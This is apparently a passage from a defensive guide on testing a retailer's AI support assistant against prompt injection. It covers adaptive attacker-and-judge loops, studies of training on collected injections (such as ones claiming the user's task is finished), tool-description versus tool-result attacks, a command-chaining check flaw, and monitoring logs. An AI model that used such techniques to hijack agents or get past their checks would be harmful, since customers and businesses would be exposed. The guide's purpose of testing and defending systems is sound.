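In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

An adaptive test usually needs two extra models. One writes an attack, and after the assistant responds, the other judges how close the attack came to its goal. The first model uses that judgement to write the next attempt. The retailer should give the attacking model a description of its defences, so that the result doesn't depend on keeping them secret. The retailer should also record how many attempts the attacker had for each case. With 250 attempts at each of 40 cases, the assistant would run 10,000 times.

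The result is the share of cases that the attacker breaks within 250 attempts. The retailer cannot use this share as *p*, the success rate per attempt, in the earlier formula for repeated attempts, because it already includes the effect of repetition.

### When more attack examples gave a weaker defence

Developers often train a model on the successful attacks their tests find. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether finding more attacks leads to a better defence. It used two existing programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which learn to write injections by trial and error. Each program attacked two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 560 practice tasks.

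The researchers then trained each model on the successful attacks in two ways. Supervised training taught it to act as it would have done without the injection. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for completing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. They tested the results on 40 AgentDojo cases with three kinds of attack that were new to the models, two of them adaptive, and reported whichever attack worked best:

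| Model and training | Attacks collected (RL-Hammer / PISmith) | Hijacked after training on RL-Hammer's attacks | Hijacked after training on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 4,282 / 7,132 | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 4,282 / 7,132 | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 1,671 / 1,783 | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 1,671 / 1,783 | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

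The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups, but two of the four differences were only one case each, and the two Llama collections were almost the same size. The strongest evidence is the difference between 11 and 19, which is suggestive but could be chance with only 40 cases. The cases were also hard. Help Net Security notes that the researchers chose them because simple attacks had already worked on the unprotected Qwen model.

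He and colleagues attribute the result partly to repetition. Once an attack program finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, the program tends to reuse that trick in new words. To test this, they sorted the collected attacks by strategy and had a language model grade, from 0 to 1, how well those strategies explained a set of unseen attacks. For RL-Hammer on Qwen3-4B, the grade levelled off near 0.20, and for PISmith it stopped improving after the first two of nine rounds. They have not compared the grades with human judgement.

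The paper's own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attack program for successful attacks that use a new strategy, and its grade on the same model reached about 0.60. PIPETTE also changes how the agent learns from the attacks. Three models faced adaptive attackers after this training, and the attackers broke between zero and four of the 40 cases on each. The attacking model had only 4 billion parameters, so a stronger one might do better.

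The study gives the retailer a reason to ask how many techniques a test covered, not just how many attacks it found. Help Net Security suggests asking security vendors the same question. It also suggests asking how the agent fared against an attacker with hundreds of attempts and how often it still finished its job. The retailer should also reserve a few techniques for the final test. Otherwise, its developers may block the attacks they have seen but not similar ones.

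### How rarely defences meet real services

Published results may not predict how well a defence will work in the retailer's system. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 120 studies and found that only 15 of 50 defences (30%) were tested on a production service, compared with 45 of 70 attack and measurement studies (64%). Most of the defences were tested against attacks only on open models that their designers controlled. Of the 20 defences meant to keep a model's behaviour within its rules, five had a full adaptive evaluation, seven a partial one and eight none.

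Their collection of studies is not exhaustive, and the two reviewers agreed least often on what counted as an adaptive evaluation. They found no study of how protections at different layers of a service work together. The support assistant combines a hosted model, a document search, several tools and a web page, so the retailer should run its attack tests on the complete system, with the live model and settings.

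### Logs and early warnings

After launch, attackers will try things that the testers did not. In his post for the NCSC, David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output, its use of tools and any API calls. For each email, the retailer could record:

- the context, with the origin of every passage in it
- the name and version of the model
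- every tool call the model requested
- the decision on each call, and the rule behind any refusal
- the payments, messages and network requests that followed

These logs contain customers' details, so the retailer should delete them after a fixed period and restrict who can read them. The log viewer also displays the model's output, so it needs the same plain-text protection as the staff web page.

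Refused tool calls deserve the most attention because they may come from an attacker who is still refining an attack. If the assistant requests another customer's order, an injection may already have misled the model, and only the lookup check prevented harm. The attacker may next try something the check permits.

Some lookups are refused only because a customer mistyped an order number. Suppose four of the assistant's lookups are refused on a normal day, but 30 are refused one morning. If they all come from conversations with the same sender, staff can take over that sender's emails. If the senders differ but the same help page appears in every context, somebody may have tampered with the page. In either case, the retailer should add the attack to its tests.

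A customer who lies about a cracked lid won't show up among the refused calls, because the software permits that refund. The retailer also needs to watch permitted actions, for example by comparing each day's refunds with the usual total and checking whether complaints about one product have suddenly jumped.

### Which tests to repeat after a change

| Change | Stub test | Attack tests | Ordinary customer emails |
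|---|---|---|---|
| New model or model version | Only if the output format changes | All of them | Yes |
| New system prompt | No | All of them | Yes |
| New tool | Yes, including combinations with existing tools | Those that use the tool, its description or its results | Yes |
| New data source | Yes, if it affects permissions or reaches a new program | Those that arrive through the new source | Yes |
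| Change to a check, the refund service or the staff page | Yes | Those aimed at the changed part | Yes |

The stub test involves no model and costs little, so the retailer can run it automatically before every software release, even when the table doesn't require it. Small changes can break a check that used to work. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova cite a fault that appeared in Anthropic's Claude Code in March 2026. When several commands were joined together, the software checked only the first against its list of forbidden commands. A stub that sent a harmless command followed by a forbidden one would have caught this.

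A hosted model may also change without the retailer's knowledge. Leong found that the same attacks succeeded at different rates on some models in different testing periods. The retailer already has a reason to send the supplier the same 50 invented emails each week, and it could add a few attacks to them. If the results changed markedly, it would have reason to repeat the full set of attacks.

A new tool or data source needs its own attack tests because a model can resist malicious text in one place and follow it in another. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with identical attack text placed either in a tool's results or in its description. In 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models, the model that was safer in one test was less safe in the other. Attacks on Gemini-3-Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through results and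 74.6% through descriptions, while for GPT-4.1 the rates were 54.9% and 6.8%.

For most models, the two rates were much closer. For the median model, testing only the results understated the higher rate by 1.4 percentage points. But the retailer has to test its own model to find out whether it is an exception. If it adds the parcel-tracking tool and writes the description itself, it can concentrate on attacks in the tool's results. If it uses the delivery company's description, it should test both the description and the results, and retest the description whenever the company changes it.
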